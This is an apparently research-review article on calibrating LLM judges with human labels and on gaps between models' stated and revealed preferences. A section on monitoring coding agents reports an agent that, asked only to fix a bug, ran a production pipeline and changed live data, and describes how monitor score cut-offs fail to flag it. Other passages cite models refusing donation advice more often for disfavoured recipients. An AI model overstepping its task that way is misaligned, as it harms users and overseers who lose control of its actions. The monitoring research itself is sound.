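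The threshold model can produce both patterns. The next table shows four invented judges that receive the same impressions, which follow a standard normal distribution, and differ only in their boundaries.

| Boundaries | Strongly contradicts | Somewhat contradicts | Neutral | Somewhat confirms | Strongly confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced around zero | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% |
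| All lowered by 1 | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% |
| Outer two moved outwards by 1 | 1% | 30% | 38% | 30% | 1% |
| Both changes | 0% | 7% | 24% | 62% | 7% |

The second judge's ratings cluster at the top of the scale, and the third's cluster in the middle. The fourth has both biases and rates most transcripts "somewhat confirms". Many "somewhat confirms" verdicts can therefore come from a judge that favours "confirms" but avoids extreme ratings.

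It is unclear why judges are lenient on one task and cautious on another. Andrade and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings teaches models to confuse truth with what satisfies a rater, while Zhang and colleagues suspect that it passes on people's reluctance to use extreme grades. This training cannot by itself explain opposite results, so the task must matter too. A failed agent run is easy to read favourably because it still consists largely of sensible steps, which a bad drawing lacks. Agent logs in a preference study look more like the failed run, but a researcher should check this by comparing the judge's grades at each end of the scale with human labels.

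### Longer and shorter scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of scores affects how well language-model judges agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six judges rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as toxicity, moral choices and summary quality. The intraclass correlation between the judges' average and the people's average was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

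All raters could give fractional scores, so a rater who wanted to express 74 out of 100 could write 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore compares numerical ranges, not numbers of options, and does not test a scale of five named grades. The closest evidence on such a scale is that Xu and colleagues found less position bias with five options than with two, and that Andrade and colleagues found a benefit from a third option.

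The ranking of the scales is also less certain than it appears from the averages. Judges agreed with people most on the 0–10 scale on MT-Bench, and most on 0–100 on a test of sentence similarity. The human raters were least consistent on 0–10, especially the six men, so the judges are only partly responsible for the low average agreement on that scale. The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is too small to base a choice on.

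The scoring range matters more when the criteria are vague. Li and colleagues rescaled each judge's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. The average correlation was 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench, where one small judge had a correlation of 0.48. Scores for a loosely worded preference statement should therefore not be compared between studies that used different ranges. Averaging over different kinds of material can hide low reliability on one of them. The panel of judges had a reliability of 0.94 on all the items together but 0.57 on the summaries alone, where human raters reached 0.93.

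### Reading a judge's activations

A judge may hold better information internally even when biases distort its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested this in *Opening LLM Judges* with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict human labels from the numbers a model computes while it reads. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better answer looks worse, the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers, while probes on the same judges matched them 84.6% of the time.

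Much of that figure could come from probes learning from their training labels to choose the shorter answer, which is correct 79.9% of the time on this test. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length, position and other surface features before training. The probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels, so the judges' activations contained relevant information that their verdicts did not reflect. Deleting the direction in the activations that carried length bias eliminated the bias but did not improve the judges' agreement with people.

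The probes' advantage over the judges' verdicts was largest on benchmarks where length alone predicted the human label. On two benchmarks where length did not predict the label, probes did slightly worse than verdicts averaged over both answer orders. The advantage also disappeared when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. On two sets of such answers in Indian languages, a probe's correlation with human scores was 0.017 higher than the judge's on one set and 0.053 lower on the other. Each set had only 80 human scores, so these comparisons could have missed a small advantage.

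A preference judge grades one transcript against one statement, and probes did not help in that format. Probes also require open weights and human labels. Unless a pilot shows a gain, a researcher with few labels would do better to use them directly on the judge's verdicts.

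## Calibration tests: adjusting verdicts with human labels

The simplest use of human labels is to correct the share of transcripts that a judge marks as confirming a preference. This share usually differs from the true share because missed confirmations lower it, false confirmations raise it, and the two rarely cancel out.

### Correcting the rate of confirmations

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. Let t be the true share of confirmations. The judge finds a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Among the remaining transcripts, it wrongly marks a fraction equal to 1 minus its specificity:

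observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in t turns the right-hand side into t × J + 1 − specificity, where J is Youden's J. Solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

t = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

This example uses the invented judge from the theory section and assumes that 30% of the transcripts confirm the preference. If the researcher counts any confirming grade, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75, and the measured rate is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 40%. If only "strongly confirms" counts, sensitivity is 0.45, specificity is 0.95, and the measured rate is 17%. The correction recovers the true rate in both cases: (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.30, and (0.17 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.30. Without the correction, two researchers using the same judge on the same transcripts could publish rates of 40% and 17%.

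The direction of the error depends on the true rate. With this judge, counting any confirming grade overstates true rates below 50%, while counting only the strong grade understates true rates above about 8%.

The researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled transcripts, so the corrected rate needs a confidence interval. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty in the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, then divide by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so halving J doubles the margin of error. They also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each error rate, which keeps a judge that got 10 of 10 cases right from being treated as perfect. In their simulations, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never did, because it was narrow and centred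 on a biased estimate.

The corrected intervals can be wide. With 1,000 judged transcripts and 100 human labels of each kind (confirming and not confirming), the invented judge's interval runs from about 15% to 44% for any confirming grade, and from 16% to 41% for the strong grade alone. The strong grade has a lower J, but its interval is slightly narrower because most of these transcripts do not confirm the preference and the judge seldom gives those the strong grade.

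### How many labels to collect

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and marks 30% of answers as correct. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and truncating the interval at zero removes about half of it. If the same judge marked 50% of answers as correct, the corrected rate would be 33%, and by the same formula an interval that short would need nearly 900 labels.

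They also advise on how to divide the labels. The researcher first labels a small pilot set, for instance ten transcripts of each kind, and estimates both error rates. The rest of the budget then follows this ratio:

non-confirming labels / confirming labels = (1 / observed rate − 1) × √(false-confirmation rate / missed-confirmation rate)

For the invented judge with any confirming grade, this comes to 1.5, so 200 labels would divide into 120 and 80. But nobody knows which kind a transcript is until people have read it. If the researcher selects transcripts by the judge's verdict, and people read mainly those marked "confirms", the judge's sensitivity looks too high unless the researcher corrects for the uneven sampling.

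Human labels alone may give a more precise estimate than the corrected judge. If people label 200 randomly chosen transcripts and find confirmations in 30%, the margin of error is about 6 points, less than half the margin from the correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone, assuming that it can read an unlimited number of transcripts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the corrected judge does better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. They checked seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, against these conditions using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. None met the conditions, although the stronger ones came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

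The correction can even make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate on each of 100 random splits of the data, with 10% of the data used for calibration. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, raw verdicts never reproduced the ranking from human votes, while corrected verdicts did so in 37 splits. With GPT-4.1, raw verdicts reproduced it in 86 splits and corrected verdicts in only 46, because noise in the estimated error rates did more harm than the bias that the correction removed. When 40% of the data was used for calibration, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the number of splits that matched the human ranking from 61 to 75.

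### Correcting several grades at once

The same method works for more than two outcomes. This table describes another invented judge. Each column gives the probabilities of the judge's three possible verdicts given one human label.

| Judge's verdict | People say confirms | People say neutral | People say contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
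| Contradicts | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

If the true shares are 30% confirming, 20% neutral and 50% contradicting, the judge reports 35%, 26.5% and 38.5%. The researcher can recover the true shares from the reported ones by solving three equations together, one from each row of the table. This is called inverting the matrix.

Lee and colleagues simulated this for six grades modelled on conference reviews, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", with 1,000 items and 200 labels. The simulated judge chose the middle grades too often. It reported 312 "weak accepts" where the truth was 250, and the correction brought the average down to 265. For "weak reject", the correction turned an average overcount of 22 into an average undercount of 20. The standard errors, which come from ten repetitions, imply that the corrected "weak reject" count would typically vary by about 37 from one study to the next,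 so in a single study the raw count would often be closer to the truth.

The noise comes from having to estimate many error rates. The five-grade verdict scale has 20, and when people rarely give a grade, there is almost no data on how the judge misclassifies it. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades or assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring ones. With a couple of hundred labels, merging the grades into confirming and not confirming is probably wiser than correcting all five.

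### Why one correction should not serve two assistants

The Rogan-Gladen correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled transcripts as on the ones under study. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when a researcher estimates these rates on one model and applies them to another. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and the answer key supplied the true labels. The judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. On biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points. The table gives the lead each method estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

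| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction for both models from Qwen's labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, explained below | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. The raw verdicts therefore put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The correction is based on the judge having the same error rates for both models. In that case, as in the tests with planted quirks, the observed difference is the true difference times J, so the correction divides the observed difference by J.

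Dividing by a J of 0.38 multiplies the raw difference by 2.6, which turns −12.7 into −33. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign, so a shared correction cannot fix a comparison if the raw verdicts put the two models in the wrong order. Correcting each model with its own labels removes this bias, but dividing by a J of 0.09 makes the result useless.

Checking that the two J values are similar helps, but it isn't enough. On mathematics questions they were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance, and the models were nearly tied (+0.3 points). The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A comparison can also be correct by luck. On law questions the same judge overrated both models by almost the same amount, 39 points, so the raw difference was correct to within 0.1 points.

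The same could easily happen in a preference study. Suppose two assistants each tell users about uncertainty on 30% of relevant occasions. For the first, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75. The second justifies itself more persuasively, which raises the judge's sensitivity to 0.85 and lowers its specificity to 0.60. The judge reports 40% for the first assistant and 53.5% for the second. Correcting both with the first assistant's error rates gives 30% and 57%, which doubles the apparent difference even though the true rates are equal. Comparing two systems on one preference therefore requires human labels for both systems. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with their intervals, and the difference in J. If these look bad, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the estimator with the most favourable result.

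### Prediction-powered inference

The last method in the table starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 and later refined it as PPI++. For a rate of confirmations, the estimate is:

rate = people's rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other transcripts − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

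Suppose people find confirmations in 32% of 200 randomly chosen transcripts. The invented judge marks 43% of the same transcripts as confirming, but only 40% of 1,000 others. The labelled sample apparently contains a few more confirmations than usual, so the estimate should be slightly lower than 32%. The number λ controls the size of this adjustment, and the researcher chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ is about 0.36, so the estimate is 0.32 + 0.36 × (0.40 − 0.43), or about 31%.

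This method works better with a poor judge because λ shrinks towards zero as J does, until the estimate depends only on the human labels. In the Rogan-Gladen correction, a small J magnifies every error. The next table compares the methods for the example with a true rate of 30%, using 1,000 judged transcripts and 200 labels.

| Method | Average estimate | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
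| Raw count of any confirming grade | 40% | 3 |
| Raw count of "strongly confirms" | 17% | 2 |
| Rogan-Gladen, any confirming grade | about 30% | 15 |
| Rogan-Gladen, "strongly confirms" | about 30% | 12 |
| Human labels alone | 30% | 6.4 |
| PPI++, any confirming grade | 30% | 5.7 |

For this judge, the thousand extra verdicts are worth about 45 more human labels. A better judge would add more, but *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) argues that for the strongest models, using a judge will help no more than doubling the number of human labels. The large savings that make judges attractive mostly disappear when the goal is an unbiased rate.

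PPI++ can also fail. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly identified the better model, but its interval did not contain the true size of that model's lead. Lee and colleagues object that PPI++ becomes biased when the share of confirmations differs between the labelled set and the study. Suppose the labels come from older transcripts in which 60% confirmed the preference, but the rate in the study is 30%. With the invented judge, PPI++ would report about 53%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 30%, provided the judge's error rates had not changed.

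The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Lee and colleagues consider a change in how often the behaviour occurs, while Fiedler considers a change in how well the judge recognises it. Switching to a new assistant probably changes both. Labelling a fresh random sample of each assistant's transcripts avoids both problems, and PPI++ is then the better choice. The Rogan-Gladen correction is for researchers who have to reuse old labels and have good reason to think the judge's errors are stable.

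### Translating the judge's grades into people's grades

A corrected rate describes a whole set of transcripts, but to read a single verdict correctly, a researcher has to know which grade people would have given. Streaming quantile matching, which did best overall among the 17 adjustments that Subasic and colleagues compared, converts the judge's grades to human grades by rank. For each of the judge's grades, it calculates the share of labelled transcripts that the judge gave that grade or a lower one, then finds the human grade with the same share at or below it. The example below uses invented data.

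| Grade | People gave this or lower | Judge gave this or lower | Translated grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly contradicts | 10% | 3% | Strongly contradicts |
| Somewhat contradicts | 30% | 15% | Somewhat contradicts |
| Neutral | 60% | 25% | Somewhat contradicts |
| Somewhat confirms | 85% | 55% | Neutral |
| Strongly confirms | 100% | 100% | Strongly confirms |

The cumulative share of the judge's verdicts reaches 55% at "somewhat confirms". The cumulative share of people's grades passes 55% at "neutral", so the method translates the judge's "somewhat confirms" to "neutral". "Streaming" means that the method updates its running counts, and therefore the translation, with every new label.

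In the last row, the judge gave "strongly confirms" to 45% of the transcripts and people gave it to 15%, but the formula leaves that grade unchanged because the cumulative share at the top grade is always 100%. Quantile matching therefore does not correct the most important error of a judge that gives "strongly confirms" too often. The method also uses only the two distributions, not which transcripts received which grades, so it makes the same adjustment for a judge that agrees with people as for one that assigns grades at random in the same proportions.

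Subasic and colleagues tested the adjustments on four judges and five datasets of summaries, chatbot answers and conversations, all with human ratings from 1 to 5. Quantile matching reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 of a grade, and raised the share of exact matches to 55%. Several other methods did marginally better on one or both of these measures, but only a variant of quantile matching came closer to people's overall distribution of grades. It is uncertain how clear quantile matching's lead is, because the paper reports 7 first places out of 15 for it in the results table but 11 in the conclusion.

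Stopping after 200 labels was enough to bring the error to about 5–6% above the lowest that the same run reached, and stopping after 100 brought it to about 9% above. Both fixed limits worked better than rules for detecting when the error had stopped falling. On one dataset, BiGGen Bench, no method came close to the target, however many labels it had, because each item has its own scoring rubric and a single translation cannot fit them all. Pooling transcripts from many preference statements could cause the same failure, so researchers should fit a separate translation for each statement where they have enough labels.

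### Turning a grade into probabilities with few labels

Quantile matching returns another grade, but the rule for accepting a confirmation, which weighs false acceptances against missed confirmations, needs a probability. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) estimates that probability from the probabilities a language model assigns to all the grades, using a method with five adjustable numbers.

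The first number, a temperature, softens the model's probabilities, because the tested models put an average of 92–96% on a single grade. An offset then moves every grade up or down the scale, and a gain stretches or compresses the scale. The fourth number sets the width of the bell curve that spreads probability around the new position. The fifth mixes the result with the overall frequency of each grade in the labelled set, in case the model's reading is unreliable.

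Suppose a judge puts nearly all its probability on "somewhat confirms", and the labels show that it is half a grade too generous. The offset moves the reading halfway between "neutral" and "somewhat confirms". If we then apply a moderate spread and give a 10% weight to the overall frequencies of people's grades in the last table, the result is about 43% for "neutral", 42% for "somewhat confirms" and 7% for "strongly confirms". People would then call this transcript a confirmation about 49% of the time.

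With so few numbers to fit, Wang and colleagues can average over many plausible values instead of relying on a single best guess. They also blend the result with three standard adjustments. They tested on Amazon reviews, where the model predicted the star rating, and on transcribed video clips with seven levels of sentiment. In 76 of 80 settings, with 5 to 100 labels, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods (log loss is a penalty that grows as the probability given to the true grade falls). With 20 labels, it did as well as the strongest alternative did with 28 to 54.

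CORDIAL's advantage disappears as labels accumulate. Dirichlet calibration, which fits a separate adjustment for every pair of grades, clearly overtook it somewhere between 500 and 2,000 labels, depending on the dataset. With only 20 labels, though, such flexible methods often reversed neighbouring grades, so that a higher reading from the model led to a lower prediction. Dirichlet calibration did this in 45% to 70% of fits, and CORDIAL in at most 10%. On the verdict scale, a reversal would make "strongly confirms" weaker evidence than "somewhat confirms".

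These results are limited evidence about preference judging. CORDIAL improved the quality of the probabilities, but its accuracy was about the same as that of the three standard adjustments alone. Predicting a star rating is also easier than interpreting an agent's log, and all four models were older open-weight ones whose probabilities are available, while many commercial judges don't provide them.

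### Why a cut-off does not carry over to another judge

Each of these adjustments applies only to the judge it was made for, because judges can score differently even when they follow the same rubric. For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had 16 models use the same rubric to score 2,904 coding sessions from 1 to 10 for the severity of a planted failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and the Claude models low ones.

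In one session, the user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran the whole production pipeline and changed live data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but scored it 2 because the run finished without errors. Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6 and GPT-5.5 a 7. In another session, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave this a 1, Opus 4.8 a 3, GPT-5.5 a 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano an 8.

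With a cut-off of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both sessions and Opus 4.8 would flag neither. With a cut-off of 5, Opus would flag only the first, which is the sensible result. No cut-off separates the two sessions for GPT-5.5. Apollo Research also found that some models score minor failures too high and serious ones too low, which adding or subtracting a constant cannot correct.

Apollo's reference scores (8 for the pipeline and 2 for the token) may be biased too, because they came from a more elaborate set of models that were given information about what had been planted. But the differences between judges don't depend on the reference. A researcher who replaces a judge should have the new one grade the transcripts that people have already labelled and then choose the cut-off again, which requires no new human labels.

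### Judges that refer uncertain transcripts to people

A judge can also withhold its verdict when it is likely to be wrong. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let cheaper judges decide the cases they were confident about and passed the rest to stronger ones. They set the confidence threshold to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. On a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, their system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases.

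*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a running total to set the threshold for accepting a judge's verdicts. The judge compares two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities, and its uncertainty is highest when the average is near 50%. The researcher picks a limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts, say 10%. On the labelled set, each correct accepted verdict then adds 0.1 to the total and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method accepts as many verdicts as it can while keeping the total at 1 or above, so 100 accepted verdicts may include at most 9 errors. On three benchmarks, with 1,000 labels each for setting the threshold, the error rate among accepted verdicts was 9.7–9.9%.

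This limit holds on average across possible labelled sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too loose. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* aims for the stronger guarantee that the threshold is safe with 95% confidence. Under that standard, 100 accepted verdicts on the labelled set can include at most 4 errors. The method judges single answers as true or false, which is closer to preference judging. When the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again. In a preference study, the second attempt could use a fuller version of the log.

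The proof in that paper covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches through many pairs of thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts. This search favours thresholds that did well by luck. The paper therefore also reports a stricter version that accounts for the search, and a researcher who needs the guarantee should use it.

All these guarantees require the labelled transcripts and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes them except which ones people labelled. A new assistant or type of scenario breaks this condition. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites work showing that such guarantees fail after the data shifts unless someone verifies them again. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring the thresholds on recent data and resetting them when they drift, which takes little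 computing time but still needs current labels.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, point out that the method of Jung and colleagues also assumes people disagree with the judge less often when its confidence is higher. This assumption fails if the judge is most confident when a persuasive explanation has misled it. SCOPE's limit does not depend on the quality of the confidence score, so a poor score only makes the judge refer more cases.

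A judge can also meet an overall error limit while getting one type of verdict mostly wrong. Suppose it accepts 900 verdicts of "confirms", of which 5% are wrong, and 100 of "contradicts", of which 55% are wrong. The total is 100 errors in 1,000, exactly 10%, but most of the reported contradictions are false. Setting a separate threshold for each verdict prevents this but requires more labels. Badshah and colleagues left ties out of their data, so their results provide little evidence about transcripts that people would call neutral.

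Instead of withholding a verdict, some methods return a set of possible verdicts, such as "neutral or somewhat confirms", that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. *CS-WCP* (2026) warns that this does not make a judge accurate or unbiased, since even an uninformative judge can satisfy the guarantee by listing every verdict. It recommends treating a large set as an abstention.

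Referral also affects the measured rate of confirmations, because the referred transcripts differ from the rest. Suppose a judge decides 700 of 1,000 transcripts correctly and finds confirmations in 20% of them, while 53% of the 300 it refers are confirmations. The true rate is 30%, but a researcher who ignores the referred transcripts will report 20%. To correct this, people could read a random sample of 60 referred transcripts instead of all 300. That would estimate the rate among referred transcripts to within about 13 percentage points, and the overall rate to within about 4, because referred transcripts make up less than a third of the total.

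## Studies comparing what models say they prefer with what they do

Human labels can correct a judge's mistakes, but a correct verdict of "contradicts" shows only that one transcript does not fit one statement, not that the model lacks the preference. Several studies use answers that need little or no interpretation, such as a letter or a name, but their conclusions still depend heavily on how the researchers asked and which answers they counted.

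### Early reports of a gap

Gu and colleagues changed one detail of a scenario at a time to see what changed a model's choice. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to steer a driverless car away from five pedestrians when swerving would hit one other person, but not when it would hit two. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but the principle GPT-4.1 agreed to doesn't specify whether to sacrifice two lives to save five.

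Another of their cases is harder to dismiss. GPT-4.1 said that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. It picked the more attractive candidate when playing "Peter", but when playing "Kate", with the same looks and income, it picked the higher earner. It justified the second choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender. But the general question was about people's priorities, not the model's own.

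Psychologists call the difference between people's stated values and their actions the value-action gap. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for it in seven models. They asked each model whether it agreed with each of 56 values in each of 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, then had it choose between two prewritten actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. Depending on the model, the chosen action contradicted the model's stated view in 14–19% of the 7,392 cases.

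The paper's alignment scores look much worse than that. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18 out of 1 because the score is an F1 for the "disagree" answers, which are a minority. Calculated from the published counts, its F1 for the "agree" answers would be about 0.89. The choice of measure also affects the ranking, since GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches but GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1.

Some of the mismatches may also come from flaws in the prewritten actions. Annotators with the relevant cultural backgrounds rated only 88% of a sample of 90 as correct. In one mismatch, a model rejected "social power" at work but chose an action in which a team leader delegates tasks and enforces deadlines, which could be ordinary management.

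A similar problem affects studies of people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with how they rated AI answers. It found almost no match when it measured the qualities people named by features of the text, but a positive match when it used other people's impressions instead.

### What happens when researchers discard neutral answers

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts required a choice. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied neutral answers in *Mind the Gap*. They ranked 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and creativity, in two ways for each of 24 models.

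For the stated ranking, models said which value in every possible pair should take priority. For the revealed ranking, they chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether to report a lie or let it continue in order to save a life. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. A chess-style rating system turned the wins and losses into ranks.

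The judge, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the answers into four classes: the first option, the second option, "equal" and "depends". This is an easy task for a judge, especially since the researchers prompted models to begin their answers to the dilemmas with their choice. The researchers then excluded all "equal" and "depends" answers from the rankings.

When models had to choose in both the stated questions and the dilemmas, the rank correlation between their stated and revealed values varied widely, and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing neutral answers to the stated questions raised the correlation across models, to about 0.7 for the Llama model. When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

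Discarding neutral answers can explain both the rise and the fall. If a model with no firm priority between creativity and adaptability has to pick one, its choice may depend on the connotations of the two words. That answer counts as much in the ranking as a firm one. If the model can say "depends", weak comparisons drop out and the ranking is based on firmer ones. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the stated-preference questions, but each pair appeared in five wordings and both orders, so most models still had enough definite answers for a ranking.

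In the dilemmas, the same rule can remove nearly all the data. Suppose only 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas get a definite answer, each dilemma tests four of the 16 values, and the values' true win rates are spread evenly between 40% and 60%. Each win rate would then be based on about 38 dilemmas instead of 750, and the extra noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.7 to about 0.4. With only 30 definite answers, the correlation would fall to about 0.2. The study excluded models only if more than 99% of their answers were neutral, so a model with only 30 definite answers could remain in the results.

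The remaining dilemmas are also a biased sample, because a model that may answer "depends" will tend to choose an action when the details make it clearly better. Such choices reveal little about the model's general priorities. Chance can explain the negative correlations, since with 16 values, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about 5% of the time.

The 0.7 figure describes how well the priorities a model volunteers predict its choices when it has to make one. A figure near zero is weak evidence when most answers are neutral, and it does not show that behaviour contradicts the stated values. Neither figure is the model's true consistency. Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting the share of neutral answers in each setting alongside the agreement among definite answers.

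More capable models had higher correlations (0.58 across 16 models) when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers, but there was no clear trend under the other two arrangements.

### Five ways of asking about the same outcomes

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes fixed and varied the method of asking. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. Eight models faced each outcome under five methods, five times each:

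- choosing between two outcomes
- predicting that choice in advance
- giving up points to avoid an outcome whose intensity the prompt describes in numbers
- doing the same with intensity described in words
- stating how much of one outcome is worth how much of another

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which divides the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. If one model accepts shutdown more readily than another under all five methods, the difference counts as variation between models. If the first model is more accepting when choosing between two outcomes but less accepting when naming a price, the difference depends on the combination of model and method. The table gives each source's share of the total variance.

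| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Outcomes that score higher or lower across models and methods | 17.9% |
| Outcomes that score differently under different methods, for all models | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that hold across methods | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the method | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeated answers | 31.1% |

Differences between models therefore make up 21.3% of the variance, and 87.6% of that part changes with the method (18.6 / 21.3, before rounding). Because the estimates are noisy, simulated data in which the method had no effect still gave an average of 28%, so only the excess over that level is evidence that the method matters. The 87.6% describes only differences between models, so it does not mean that most of a measured preference is an artefact. If all models disliked an outcome under every method, that preference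 would count in the first row of the table and have no effect on the 87.6%.

The same theory predicts how reliable a model's profile of preferences would be with more methods or more repetitions. Let m be the variance between models that holds across methods, x the variance that changes with the method, and e the variance between repeated answers. With k methods and n repetitions of each:

reliability = m / (m + x/k + e/(k × n))

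A single answer under a single method has a reliability of 0.05. Using five methods with five repetitions each raises it to 0.35, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods. Repetition alone can't help much, because reliability with one method never exceeds m / (m + x), or 0.12.

Only similar methods agreed with each other. Scores from choosing and from predicting the choice had a correlation of 0.99, and scores from the two methods with points had a correlation of 0.86. Between choosing and the methods with points, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.29. Consistency under one format is therefore weak evidence of a preference that would appear under another. Alexander and Kling (2026) make a related point in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, using a survey on the value of clean water. A coherent answer need not be correct, and the two newest of their six models passed every scorable test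 of economic coherence but differed in how well separate measures agreed.

Hung's study has serious limits. It is one person's project from a research sprint in August 2026. The analysis needs a score in every cell, so the main result covers five models and omits Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, which had too many unusable answers. Claude refused 18.4% of the scored questions, so the gaps were not random. Hung also planned a behavioural task but did not build it, so the study compares different ways of asking models what they prefer, but does not test whether their answers match what they do.

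The main lesson for a study that uses a judge is that a transcript contradicting a preference statement may reveal a fault in the statement if the researcher derived it from one question format. Hung's results for single outcomes suggest that this risk is lowest for attitudes to human oversight, which separated the five models reliably across methods (0.89). Attitudes to weight deletion and memory did not separate them at all.

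### Choices that need no verdict

Researchers can avoid judging transcripts by giving models tasks in which their choices are the data. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. In separate conversations, the models advised users on donations and carried out tasks, without being told to act on those preferences.

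Preferences predicted advice very well. The rank correlation was 0.94–0.98 when models recommended one of two recipients and 0.80–0.91 when they divided $100,000 among 36. But when a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a recipient, only two models answered more accurately for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, and a third did worse for them. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer agentic tasks, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

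The link between stated preferences and behaviour seems to weaken as the behaviour becomes less like the original question. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" both ask for one of two names, and Hung's near-perfect correlation between similar formats suggests that part of the 0.94–0.98 comes from this resemblance. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences.

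Refusals gave a less obvious signal. All five models refused more often to give advice about donating to recipients they liked less. For the most-preferred recipients, three of the models justified 96–99% of their refusals by saying that donating is a personal decision. A judge reading one such refusal would probably, and reasonably, call it neutral. The preference shows only in how often the model refuses for different recipients, so a judge couldn't detect it from a single transcript.

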